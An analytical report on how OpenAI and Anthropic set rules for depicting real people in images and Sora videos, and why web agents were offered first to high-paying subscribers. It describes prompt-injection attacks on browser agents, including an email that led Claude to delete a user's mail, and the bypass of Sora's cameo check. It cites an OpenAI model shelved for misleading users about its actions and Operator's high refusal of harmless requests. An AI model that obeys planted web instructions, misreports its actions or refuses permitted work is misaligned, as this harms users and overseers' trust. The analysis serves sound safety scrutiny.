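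The opt-out also works poorly for some people. One reader asked Jang about opt-outs for "normal" figures. The model can draw a famous person from a name alone, but a user can also get a picture of a neighbour by uploading a photograph. OpenAI's addendum offers the opt-out to public figures and doesn't explain whether it would also prevent edits to uploaded photographs of people who had opted out. For most people, then, protection depended mainly on the rules about sexual, violent and other harmful content.

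A politician who opts out may avoid satire as well as deception, although satire was one of OpenAI's reasons for the change. Any rule that leaves the choice to the person depicted has this problem. A rule based on the picture's content would treat a flattering portrait, a joke and a forged confession differently, but the system would have to tell them apart.

OpenAI treated voices and artistic styles differently from faces. Its proposed no-go list for synthetic voices would protect prominent people without their having to ask, and it kept a default refusal for pictures in the style of a living artist. The stricter rule for voices may be justified because a voice can authorise a bank transfer over the telephone, but it's harder to see why a painter's style should get automatic protection when the painter's face doesn't.

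### Pressure from rivals in 2025

OpenAI's rivals offered looser rules at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reported that Grok 3, the chatbot from xAI, placed almost no restrictions on images made with its Aurora model. It thought that there was probably more to OpenAI's change than Jang's explanation, and also pointed to political pressure in the United States on AI companies to moderate less and be "less woke". (xAI's permissiveness later ended in a scandal over Grok's images in 2026.)

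OpenAI showed GPT-4o's image output in May 2024 but took more than ten months to release it, and Willison (2025), in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, noted that Google's Gemini had offered the feature first. Competition from Google could have encouraged OpenAI to launch the tool, but it doesn't explain the looser rule on faces, since OpenAI could have released the new model with the DALL·E 3 block still in place.

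This change has the weakest published evidence behind it of all OpenAI's changes to its rules on faces. OpenAI had set no condition for lifting the block, and it reported no test of the newly permitted images. The timing fits competition with xAI, but it also fits a sincere change of mind about how much a company should forbid. Jang's essay supports the second explanation, although a company trying to keep up with a rival would also have good reason to publish it. OpenAI did keep its limits on children and sexual images, so it didn't copy xAI's rules wholesale.

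### More realistic images in 2026

OpenAI announced no change to its rule on faces when it released its next two major image models, ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026 and Images 2.5 on 8 September. Both times, it warned that the models' greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, including political and sexual ones.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 describes the checks. Classifiers examine a request before it reaches the image model. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, then inspects all the text and any uploaded pictures, and examines the finished image before the user sees it. The first check might block a request to put a real senator in a compromising scene. If the user disguises the request, the last check can still catch the image.

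OpenAI tested the checks with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI also tested "thinking mode", in which the model reasons and can search the web before drawing. It ran the prompts more than once in this mode because so few attempts produced a forbidden image.

| Test of Images 2.0, April 2026 | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
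|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 598 | 357 |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 529 | 222 |
| Of these, caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In both modes, more than 99% of attempts ended safely. In standard mode, the model drew many forbidden images, and the checks caught nearly all of them. In thinking mode, it more often responded to a harmful request with a harmless picture, so the checks had fewer forbidden images to catch, but they missed a larger share of them.

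The table also shows that the two checks together catch more forbidden images than either does alone. In standard mode, the image check missed 12.7% of these images and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 2.9%, or 20 images, would get past both. The number was 27, so some images probably got past both checks for the same reason.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI replaced the first classifiers with checks by language models. It also added a check that analyzes the uploaded picture and the prompt together, since a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction can produce a harmful edit. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) compares the two new versions, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0.

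| Adversarial prompts that ended in an unsafe image shown | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Flare | Images 2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 2.07% | 1.04% | 0.52% |
| Political content | 1.06% | 0.71% | 0.35% |
| Other, including compromising depictions of real people | 2.08% | 1.53% | 1.64% |

Every new figure in the table is lower, but none of the differences is statistically significant. OpenAI compared the models prompt by prompt and tested whether chance alone could produce the gap. The counts behind the percentages are probably small. OpenAI doesn't state how many sexual prompts it used, but four, two and one failures in 193 prompts would give 2.07%, 1.04% and 0.52%. The apparent fourfold improvement could then come from a difference of three images. The results are consistent with Images 2.5 being somewhat safer, and equally consistent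 with no improvement.

They also provide little information about faces in particular. Compromising depictions of real people are in the same category as religious satire and attempts to trick the model, so outsiders can't separate them. OpenAI published a false refusal rate for GPT-4o's image generation in 2025 but not for either 2026 model. Each unsafe image counts as one failure however convincing it is, so a more realistic model could do more damage at the same failure rate.

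In April, about 0.9% of the prompts given to Images 2.0 in standard mode led to a forbidden image that both checks missed, compared with 1.64% in September. OpenAI doesn't explain the increase, but it may have changed the prompts, the grading or the version of the model it tested.

OpenAI warns that neither test estimates how often ordinary users see unsafe images. If one real request in 10,000 were as hostile as the test prompts (an invented number), then at Sunburst's rate of 1.09%, about one request in a million would produce an unsafe image. If one in 100 were that hostile (also invented), about 109 in a million would. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing what its monitoring finds in real traffic, as it did on a small scale in May 2022.

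## How did OpenAI's video generator come to accept photographs of real people?

From September 2022, OpenAI let users of its image generator edit photographs of real people who had consented. It was much stricter at first with Sora, its video generator, which can turn one photograph into a clip of the person doing something that never happened. When Sora launched in December 2024, only a small group of testers could upload pictures of people. By late March 2026, ordinary users could too, if they declared that the people shown had agreed.

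### The pilot of 2024

OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024 and opened it to ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers on 9 December. Users could type a description or upload a picture for the model to animate. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) called uploads of real people a "vector of potential misuse", and the company limited them to invited testers in a likeness pilot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) reported that only those testers could make videos of humans, but OpenAI's documents describe a limit on uploads.

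In *Sora is here* (2024), OpenAI promised to open the function to more users "as we refine our deepfake mitigations". It stated this condition in advance but named no test or score, so outsiders could not tell when it had refined the mitigations enough.

Before the launch, outside testers in nine countries tested Sora from September into December and examined more than 15,000 generations. They uploaded many kinds of pictures, including some of public figures, and found gaps in the filters on both uploads and finished videos. They also found that Sora's editing tools could turn a harmless upload into an erotic, violent or deceptive video, which a filter that checks only uploads can't prevent. Testers got further than any single prompt could take them by uploading the most worrying clip they had made as the starting point for the next one.

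OpenAI responded by tightening its thresholds for uploads that include people. It also had a filter for prompts that put individuals in harmful or misleading scenes. A wider release of the pilot would depend on this filter more than on any other, but OpenAI published no score for it. It did publish scores on related problems. The full system stopped 97.59% of about 200 forbidden requests for nudity or suggestive content. A classifier meant to keep children out of uploads recognised 1,555 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children and wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic pictures of adults.

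More than 300 artists and other early users had already made over 500,000 requests, and some had told OpenAI that animating pictures of people was a powerful creative tool.

### Cameos instead of photographs

OpenAI released its next model, Sora 2, on 30 September 2025 without widening the pilot. The model added speech and other sound, and it launched with an invitation-only social app. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company now blocked all video uploads and any uploaded image that showed a realistic person. Users who wanted a real person in a video had to use a new feature, the cameo.

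People create their own cameos, which let friends put them in videos. They record themselves in the app while following a series of instructions meant to stop anyone else from posing as them, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos*. The app captures their face and voice, and they decide who may use their likeness. When OpenAI later let users make characters from pets and objects, the choices for who could use a character were "only me", people the owner approves, mutual followers or everyone, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas*.

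A user can see and delete any video a friend makes with her likeness, including unpublished drafts. She can also withdraw a friend's permission at any time, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). Withdrawing permission prevents new videos but doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Cameo, a company that sells personal videos from celebrities, won a legal challenge over the name "cameos", and OpenAI then renamed them "characters".

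The cameo is a stricter version of the consent recording that OpenAI now requires for custom voices, because the person also controls what happens afterwards. Its weak point is the check at the start. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection and so profits from worry about deepfakes, told TIME that it got past the check within 24 hours of trying, using public footage of chief executives and entertainers from earnings calls and interviews. It succeeded with every person it tried to impersonate. Its chief executive, Ben Colman, said "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated deepfake system, but did not dispute that the attack had worked.

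OpenAI also tested what people could do with a likeness once they had one. It ran thousands of hostile prompts through a version of Sora 2 that doesn't refuse requests, then checked whether its filters caught the resulting videos. For sexual content that used someone's likeness, the filters stopped 98.4% of the forbidden videos and let through 97.6% of the acceptable ones. If a user made ten different attempts and the filters' mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 15% (1 − 0.984^10). OpenAI penalises users who break its rules, which should stop some of them before the tenth attempt.

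### Dead celebrities and the King estate

Sora 2's rules protected living public figures better than OpenAI's still-image rules, which let users depict adult public figures who had not opted out. Sora was supposed to refuse to show living celebrities unless they had made a cameo. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review article, describes how users could still depict dead celebrities at launch.

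Users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and saying crude or racist things, according to The Public's Radio's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after disrespectful depictions*. His daughter Bernice King objected. On 16 October 2025, 16 days after the launch, OpenAI and the King estate said in a joint statement that Sora would stop producing his likeness while the company strengthened its rules for historical figures. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said there were free speech interests in depicting such figures, but it let the representatives of other dead people request the same exclusion.

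A dead person can't record a cameo, so OpenAI couldn't simply extend the rule for the living. It could have blocked videos of the dead unless their estates gave permission. Instead, it allowed them by default, so families had to discover the videos before they could object. King was not the only dead person depicted. Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) names Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers, and reports that OpenAI acted only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union.

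OpenAI also gave cameo owners more control that month, letting them bar their likeness from political videos or from videos containing certain words. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora* attributes the change to criticism of abusive deepfakes. So in the first weeks after launch, OpenAI tightened its rules on likeness in response to harm it had seen. Iterative deployment is supposed to work this way, although the people depicted were harmed before the rules changed.

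### Consent on the uploader's word

By 23 March 2026, OpenAI had begun letting users make videos from photographs of real people, a function it had held back since 2024. In *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published that day, OpenAI wrote that people could now make videos from photos of family and friends. Users must first formally declare that the people shown have consented and that they have the right to upload the picture. The exact start date is unclear. An undated post, BestHub's *Sora Now Allows Real‑Person Photo Uploads for Video Generation*, describes the change as beginning "this week" and may predate OpenAI's page.

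| | Character (cameo) | Photograph of someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of consent | The person records themselves and passes a check | The uploader's declaration |
| Control by the person shown | Chooses who may use the likeness, sees every video, can revoke permission | OpenAI describes only general tools for reporting and takedown |
| What the user supplies | Face and voice | A picture |
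| Limits on content | Extra safeguards, which the owner can make stricter | Stricter than for characters, and stricter again for young-looking people |
| Visible watermark | On many videos | Always, when the user shares the video |

The declaration probably deters some careless users and gives OpenAI a clear reason to ban those who lie, but it doesn't stop someone willing to lie. Suppose a man wants to embarrass his former partner. To make a cameo of her, he would need footage good enough to fool the check, but under the photograph rule he needs only one picture from her social media page and a false declaration. If she doesn't use Sora, she may learn of the video only when somebody sends it to her.

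The photograph rule therefore also weakens the cameo, because a user who has been refused a cameo could upload a photograph of its owner instead. OpenAI seems to have expected this, since it put tighter limits on videos made from photographs than on those made from characters. Because OpenAI relies on the user's word for consent, nearly all of the protection has to come from the limits on content. Those limits may have been severe. BestHub's author tried the function and found that the filters accepted only a small fraction of uploads, but this is one person's experience.

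OpenAI published no test of the new rule, no rate of misuse from the pilot and no new results for the likeness filter. It introduced the change with the words "as we continue to strengthen Sora's guardrails", which closely follow the promise of 2024. The scores from September 2025 date from when ordinary users couldn't upload a photograph of anyone. They measure whether the filters recognise sexual or violent videos, not whether they catch other videos that humiliate or deceive.

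### Seedance and the shrinking audience

BestHub interprets the change as a response to Seedance 2.0, a video model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Its post mentions unnamed observers who warned that OpenAI would lose the market if it kept blocking photographs of real people. Users had already made similar warnings in *Sora 2 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, where they complained that the developer interface rejected every image with a human face. One predicted that competitors, especially Chinese ones, would overtake OpenAI within two months. He also praised Higgsfield AI, a service that combines models from several companies, and contrasted it with OpenAI, which refused to reproduce users' own faces.

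Seedance is a poor example of a permissive rival, however. According to Cliprise, which sells AI video tools, ByteDance paused the model's global rollout on 15 March after complaints from Hollywood studios and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and resumed it on 26 March with a block on images and videos that contain real faces. If Cliprise is right, OpenAI began accepting photographs of real people while its main Chinese competitor was moving to block them. OpenAI may still have made its decision in February, when Seedance had fewer restrictions, and not reconsidered.

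The decline of Sora's audience is a stronger sign of commercial pressure. Downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to estimates by the research firm Appfigures cited in iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. The app had earned only about $2.1 million from in-app purchases. With downloads down by two-thirds in three months, OpenAI had good reason to release a function that people had requested for over a year, whatever its rivals did.

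Competition explains less about the launch of Sora 2. Meta had announced Vibes, its own app for AI videos, the week before, but OpenAI said that its Sora team had been trying the "upload yourself" feature for several months. Meta's announcement might therefore have affected the launch date, but hardly the design. OpenAI also replaced the pilot with verified consent, although extending the pilot to more users would have been the quicker way to match a rival.

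OpenAI seems to have adopted the photograph rule more because of business needs than because of evidence. It had set a vague condition, did not report whether it had been met, and replaced a check with a declaration while its audience was shrinking. However, the company had 15 months of experience with the pilot and with cameos, kept its block on public figures, and imposed stricter limits on the new function than on the old one. It may also have had private test results that justified the change. But the two best-documented events of the previous autumn, the King videos and Reality Defender's attack, were failures of its likeness protections.

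### The end of Sora

On 24 March 2026, one day after publishing the photograph rule, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. A spokesperson told Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*) that the company needed to focus and that demand for computing power was growing. The research team would keep working on simulating the physical world for robotics. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted to focus on business customers and coding before a possible stock market listing, and that ChatGPT would not offer video either.

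The closure also ended a partnership with Disney, which had agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for Sora and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* also lists falling app rankings, cheaper and better Chinese models and copyright complaints as likely causes of the closure. Nobody has linked the closure to the photograph rule. One day is too short for the rule to have caused trouble, unless OpenAI had opened the function some weeks earlier.

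The timing suggests that different parts of OpenAI were working to different plans, since a company doesn't usually publish new safety rules for a product it intends to close the next day. It also makes a purely competitive motive harder to believe, unless the people who opened the function didn't know about the closure.

OpenAI shut down Sora's website and app on 26 April and scheduled the end of the API for 24 September, according to *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Users could export their videos before the company permanently deleted their data. The notice contains no figures on how many people uploaded photographs of others during the at least 34 days when the app accepted them, or on how many of their declarations of consent were false.

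## Why were agents that act on the web offered first to the highest-paying users?

An AI agent that acts on the web puts its user at risk because it works inside their email and shopping accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have usually offered such agents first to subscribers who pay $100 or more a month. Both companies said they started with a small group to learn safely, but offering agents to these subscribers first also saves computing power and sells expensive subscriptions.

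### How a web page can instruct an agent

A web agent is an AI model that operates a browser on someone's behalf. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains how the company's first version, built on Claude, worked. Software sends Claude a screenshot. Claude chooses the next step and works out how many pixels the cursor must move to reach the right button. The software clicks or types, then sends a new screenshot. A single task can take dozens of these rounds.

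The agent reads whatever is on the page, including any instructions that an attacker has put there. In a prompt injection, the model follows those instructions as though they came from the user. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes one of the company's own tests, in which an email claimed that messages needed to be deleted for security reasons and that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude, which was only supposed to process the inbox, deleted the user's emails without asking.

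If a chatbot followed the instructions in the same email, its user would mostly get a bad summary, but an agent can delete, buy or send things before the user notices. Attackers can also hide instructions where people don't look, such as in invisible form fields or the title of a browser tab.

### Who got which agent, and when

| Start | Agent | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | Any developer using its API |
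| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | Pro subscribers in the United States |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator | Pro first, Plus and Team days later, Enterprise and Edu on 8 August |
| 25 August 2025 | Claude in Chrome, a browser extension | 1,000 Max subscribers, then all Max subscribers on 24 November and all paid plans on 18 December |
| 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Work, which replaced ChatGPT agent | On the web and phones, Pro, Enterprise and Edu first, then Plus and Business |
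| 29 September 2026 | Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents | Pro and higher plans, then Plus on 2 December |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT's upgraded Chrome extension | All plans, including Free |

OpenAI's Pro plan cost $200 a month when Operator launched, compared with $20 for Plus, according to Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*. Anthropic's Max plan cost $100 or $200 a month, and BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* adds that subscribers also had to join a waiting list and be invited.

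By late 2026 free users had web agents too. The desktop app offers ChatGPT Work on every plan, according to Quick Online Tips' *How to Use ChatGPT Agent in 2026* (2026). In Work mode, the Chrome extension can fill in forms and send messages on sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that the Chrome Web Store lists about 7 million users for the extension. The extension replaced Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent that OpenAI launched in October 2025 and shut down in August 2026.

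### Anthropic's case for starting early

Computer use wasn't offered first to the highest-paying users. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced it as a public beta for developers, who pay for what they use, and encouraged them to begin with low-risk tasks. Claude performed poorly, scoring 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks on which people generally score 70–75%.

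Anthropic used this weakness as an argument for release. The model needed only AI Safety Level 2 safeguards, which the company already had in place. Levels 3 and 4 are for models that present catastrophic risks, and Anthropic expected that computer use might make those risks worse. It judged it better to deal with the safety problems of agents while the stakes were low than to first add the function to a much more dangerous model.

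This is a good argument if the lessons carry over. They may not, because criminals have little reason to attack a clumsy agent that few people use, so a first year with few attacks may teach a developer little about what happens later.

In Anthropic's own results from August 2025, Claude in Chrome with its new safeguards was harder to trick than the existing computer use function. The company had therefore restricted the safer product to 1,000 people while any developer could use the weaker one. This is defensible because a developer can run the agent on an empty test machine, whereas a subscriber's browser is logged in to that person's accounts. But the results also mean that ten months of early release had not fixed the most important weakness, which is that agents can be tricked.

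### What the attack tests measured

For Operator, OpenAI collected 31 prompt injection scenarios that had worked against older versions of the model. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the model without protection failed in 62% of them. Instructions to be careful reduced this to 47%, and further training brought it down to 23% in the final model. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and found only one that was truly concerning.

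The 23% success rate probably overstates how often an average attack would succeed, because OpenAI chose scenarios that had worked before. The test also can't include attacks that nobody had thought of yet. OpenAI's *o3 CUA system card* reports that the rate fell from 23% to 20% when OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model, a difference of about one of the 31 scenarios.

OpenAI also built a monitor, a classifier that checks the screen and pauses the agent if it detects a possible injection. It caught 76 of 77 attempts (99% recall) with 90% precision. On 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, it raised 46 false alarms. If the precision test had included those screens, only about 62% of the alarms (76 of 122) would have been real, so OpenAI must have measured precision on a mix with fewer harmless screens. At a false alarm rate of 0.34% per screen, a task that takes 100 screens would have about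 a 29% chance of at least one needless pause, if the alarms are independent.

During one testing session, new attacks reduced the monitor's recall to 79%, and OpenAI raised it to 99% within a day. The 99% score applies only to attacks OpenAI already knew about, so a new kind of attack may get through until someone reports it.

Six months later OpenAI opened ChatGPT agent to far more people. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the new model with both versions of Operator.

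| Share of correct behaviour (higher is better) | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Protecting data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Protecting data the agent would have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asking for confirmation when needed | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

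ChatGPT agent beat the newer Operator on only one of these five tests, and it did clearly worse at protecting data it would have to fetch. In that test, the model followed such planted instructions about a third of the time. The first three rows measure the model without its monitors and confirmations, so users were better protected than these figures suggest. OpenAI published no score for how well the whole system resists injections, the number that would matter most to users.

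Anthropic tested Claude in Chrome on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The new safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. Anthropic ran the tests in "autonomous mode", in which Claude asks for confirmation less often, so users who kept confirmations on should have been safer. In a separate set covering four kinds of browser-specific attack, such as hidden form fields, the success rate fell from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic doesn't state how many attempts that set contained.

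The two companies' percentages can't be used to rank their products because each company wrote its own attacks. Newer figures are no easier to compare. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed on about 0.05% of injections that an automated attacker sent directly through the chat. Injections succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, as they do for a web agent, so the 0.05% figure covers only the easier case.

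### Why a 1% success rate still matters

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent reads 5,000 pages a year for each user, that one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and that 1% of attacks succeed. Each user then has about a 0.5% chance of falling victim that year, which means about five victims among 1,000 testers and about 5,000 among a million users. If attacks succeeded at the 11.2% rate that Anthropic measured, there would be about 54 victims among the testers and 54,000 among the million users.

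An attacker can also write 100 different injections. If each has a 1% chance of working, there is about a 63% chance that at least one does. He can then put that one on thousands of pages. It will probably work on many users' agents, because they all run the same model and tend to share its weaknesses, whereas people differ in which phishing emails fool them.

Simon Willison, the programmer who had criticised the confusing launch of GPT-4o's voice mode, doubted that better percentages would be enough. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) repeated his expectation that such browser extensions are "fatally flawed" and can't be made safe, though he gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of its announcement to the risks. The example above supports part of his view, since a function can look nearly safe in a test and still harm thousands of people. It also shows why the size of the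 first group matters, because limiting a release to 1,000 people caps the damage whatever the error rate.

### Functions held back inside the agents

OpenAI let Operator do less than its model could. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran 100 tasks that resembled ordinary use and found 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. The user could quickly undo eight of them. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI's main remedy was to make the model ask the user for confirmation before it finished an action such as a purchase. OpenAI estimates that this reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. On 607 tasks where the model should have asked for confirmation, it did so 92% of the time.

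OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists further limits. The user had to take over the browser to log in or enter payment details, and Operator declined banking transactions. On email and financial sites, "watch mode" paused the agent if the user looked away. OpenAI also made the model very quick to refuse. In a standard test, it refused 45% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o.

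Anthropic blocked Claude in Chrome from whole categories of website, including financial services. US elections were approaching during the earlier computer use beta, so Anthropic steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with two more restrictions. It switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker couldn't extract stored information about a user. It also limited the terminal, where the agent runs commands, to downloading images and certain datasets. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit both limits and watch mode.

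OpenAI has since relaxed several of these rules. Dots remember users' preferences from earlier ChatGPT conversations and can sign in to websites with passwords saved in services such as 1Password, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Plus subscribers in the United States can authorise a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. Watch mode would make little sense for an agent marketed for its ability to work while its owner is away.

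Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that OpenAI still requires explicit consent before a Dot changes a password or permanently deletes data, and that users can set their own rules. But in December 2026 OpenAI wrote that a Dot was "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", an improvement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026).

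Asking users for approval less often may make them safer, because people who must approve every step soon stop reading what they approve. It also gives prompt injections more opportunities. If a user has allowed a Dot to email colleagues, a malicious web page may be able to use that permission without triggering another request for approval. Operator's rules required a person to be at the keyboard whenever the agent logged in or paid. The new rules rely more on the model and its monitors, so published attack rates for Dots would be more useful now than they were for Operator.

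### Monitoring, computing power or money?

The companies said they wanted to watch a small group closely. OpenAI wrote that it was limiting Operator's first release to monitor real use and strengthen its safeguards before going further. Outside testers had avoided tasks that could cause real harm, so some weaknesses were bound to appear only in ordinary use. Anthropic wanted its 1,000 testers to reveal attacks that hadn't come up in its own lab tests.

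This explains why the first group was small, but not why it had to pay $200 a month. Either company could have picked 1,000 volunteers from its free users. Anthropic capped its pilot and chose whom to invite. OpenAI announced no cap for Operator, so anyone in the United States who paid $200 a month could join, and the price limited how many people did.

Computing power better explains the order in which plans got access. An agent has to process a new screenshot at every step, so one errand can use as much computing power as many chat messages. At Operator's launch, Altman promised to make it cheaper and better, according to GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator*. When ChatGPT agent came out, OpenAI postponed access for Plus and Team users until the following Monday because of "higher-than-expected demand", while Pro users outside Europe already had it, as BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is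 So High* (2025) reports. Pro subscribers could send the agent 400 messages a month and Plus subscribers 40, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* notes that users could buy more.

Plus users got the same agent with the same powers as the highest-paying users, but could use it only a tenth as much. If OpenAI had thought Plus users less able to handle the risk, it could have given them a version that couldn't reach their email, for example. A cap on use limits costs much more directly than it limits danger.

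The rollout of ChatGPT Work supports the same conclusion. The web and phone versions run on OpenAI's machines and weren't offered to users on the Free plan or on Go, a cheaper paid plan, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business Catatan Rilis* (2026). The desktop version, which Free users do get, can run on the user's own computer and use the files and apps there. That is arguably more dangerous, since a successful prompt injection could reach private documents. It also saves OpenAI the expense of supplying the computer, though OpenAI still has to run the model. If OpenAI had considered only risk, it would more likely have given Free users the web and phone versions and withheld the desktop one.

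Revenue is harder to separate from cost as a motive, because the subscribers who pay most also cover the cost of the most computing. Xataka On's *OpenAI's Curious Move With Operator* argues that OpenAI was giving up quick money, since it took no payment from partner shops and the high price kept most people out. However, offering a function only on the $200 plan also gives people a reason to buy that plan. Altman had earlier suggested a 2% fee on sales made through another ChatGPT tool, according to News Sniffer's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*, an archived newspaper report. A company that expected to rely on such fees would want as many shoppers as possible, so starting with Pro suggests that OpenAI wasn't counting on commissions in 2025.

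By September 2026 OpenAI's commercial motive was more obvious. It introduced Dots and a $500 Pro plan with higher usage on the same day, while it was preparing to list its shares.

### Does a high price select careful users?

A price can keep out some people who would misuse an agent. A spammer who wants hundreds of accounts to post fake reviews would have to pay $200 for each, and a paying customer is easier to trace and ban than an anonymous one. OpenAI divides the dangers of Operator into harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model and attacks by websites, and the price helps mainly with the first.

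Offering agents first to the highest-paying users does nothing to stop an attacker who uses a website. He doesn't need a subscription, because he can write his instructions on a page and wait for someone else's agent to read them. High-paying users may even attract him, since a lawyer who pays $200 a month probably has more money and more valuable files than a student on the free plan.

Subscribers on expensive plans may understand the technology better, since many are programmers and other heavy users. They would also report more bugs because they use the product more. But customers don't have to know what a prompt injection is to subscribe, and people who buy an agent to save time have a reason to stop supervising it.

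Anthropic also asked for testers who were comfortable with the risks and had no safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups, which a price alone does not screen for. It advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. Applicants judged their own suitability, so an accountant with client records open in another tab could still have joined. A short quiz on prompt injection, or a rule that testers use a separate browser profile without saved logins, would have selected for careful behaviour more reliably, and neither would have required a fee.

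### What opened the agents to cheaper plans

OpenAI promised in January 2025 to extend Operator to Plus, Team and Enterprise users once it was "confident in its safety and usability at scale". It didn't specify a test for this condition, or for its condition for widening Sora's likeness pilot. The published results from July are mixed. ChatGPT agent ignored stray instructions better than either version of Operator, and it asked for confirmation before all the financial transactions in one test. But it was worse than the previous version at protecting data and at refusing high-stakes financial tasks. When OpenAI dropped the old restriction, it added protections for the wider audience, including the limits on memory and the terminal. The evidence is consistent with OpenAI having thought the remaining risk acceptable, but it doesn't show that the risk had fallen.

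Perplexity, an AI search company, announced a similar agent for its Android app in the week of Operator's launch, so competition is a plausible reason for the launch's timing. But OpenAI still kept Operator on the Pro plan for almost six months. The delay of a few days in July, made to handle demand, suggests that computing power set the pace of at least that step.

Before widening access to Claude in Chrome, Anthropic wanted to get the success rate of attacks "much closer to zero" than 11.2%. It named no target, but readers could compare later rates with that one. In the notes announcing the November and December openings, Anthropic credited three months of testing and a range of new features, and referred to a separate post for the defences against prompt injection. It had written in August that other developers' browser agents were already appearing, which made the safety work "especially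 urgent". The gradual expansion from 1,000 invited testers to all Max subscribers and then to cheaper plans is consistent with using each stage to prepare for the next.

OpenAI took 179 days to bring a web agent from Pro to Plus in 2025, and 64 days to do the same with Dots in 2026. Some of the difference may reflect experience, since OpenAI had run web agents for more than a year and a half by the time it released Dots. During those 64 days, it began testing Dots with a small number of Plus users on 19 November, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). Limits on access to the underlying model can't explain why Plus users had to wait. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reported in September that OpenAI planned to give GPT-6 Astra, which powered Dots at first, to all paying customers except those on the cheapest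 plan.

The pressure from rivals was also stronger. Meta's agent Muse drew millions of downloads in September 2026, weeks before OpenAI launched Dots, and Business Standard presents the launch as a contest with Meta. The day before it launched Dots, which works without supervision, OpenAI shelved a more powerful version of Astra because the model was too prone to mislead users about its actions. In the passage PYMNTS quotes, OpenAI justified the December opening by saying that Dots had become faster, more reliable and better at following instructions. These improvements don't show how often a malicious page would succeed in using the saved passwords and payment method that Plus subscribers can now give the agent.

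## How are cyber and biology skills held back inside models that anyone can use?

GPT-6 Astra, the model that first powered OpenAI's Dots, can shop and answer email, but it can also find flaws in software and work out how an intruder could use them. Most subscribers get little help from it with this, while security teams that OpenAI has approved get more. Anthropic divides its users in a similar way with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it also restricts the models' biology skills.

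### One model with stricter or looser safeguards

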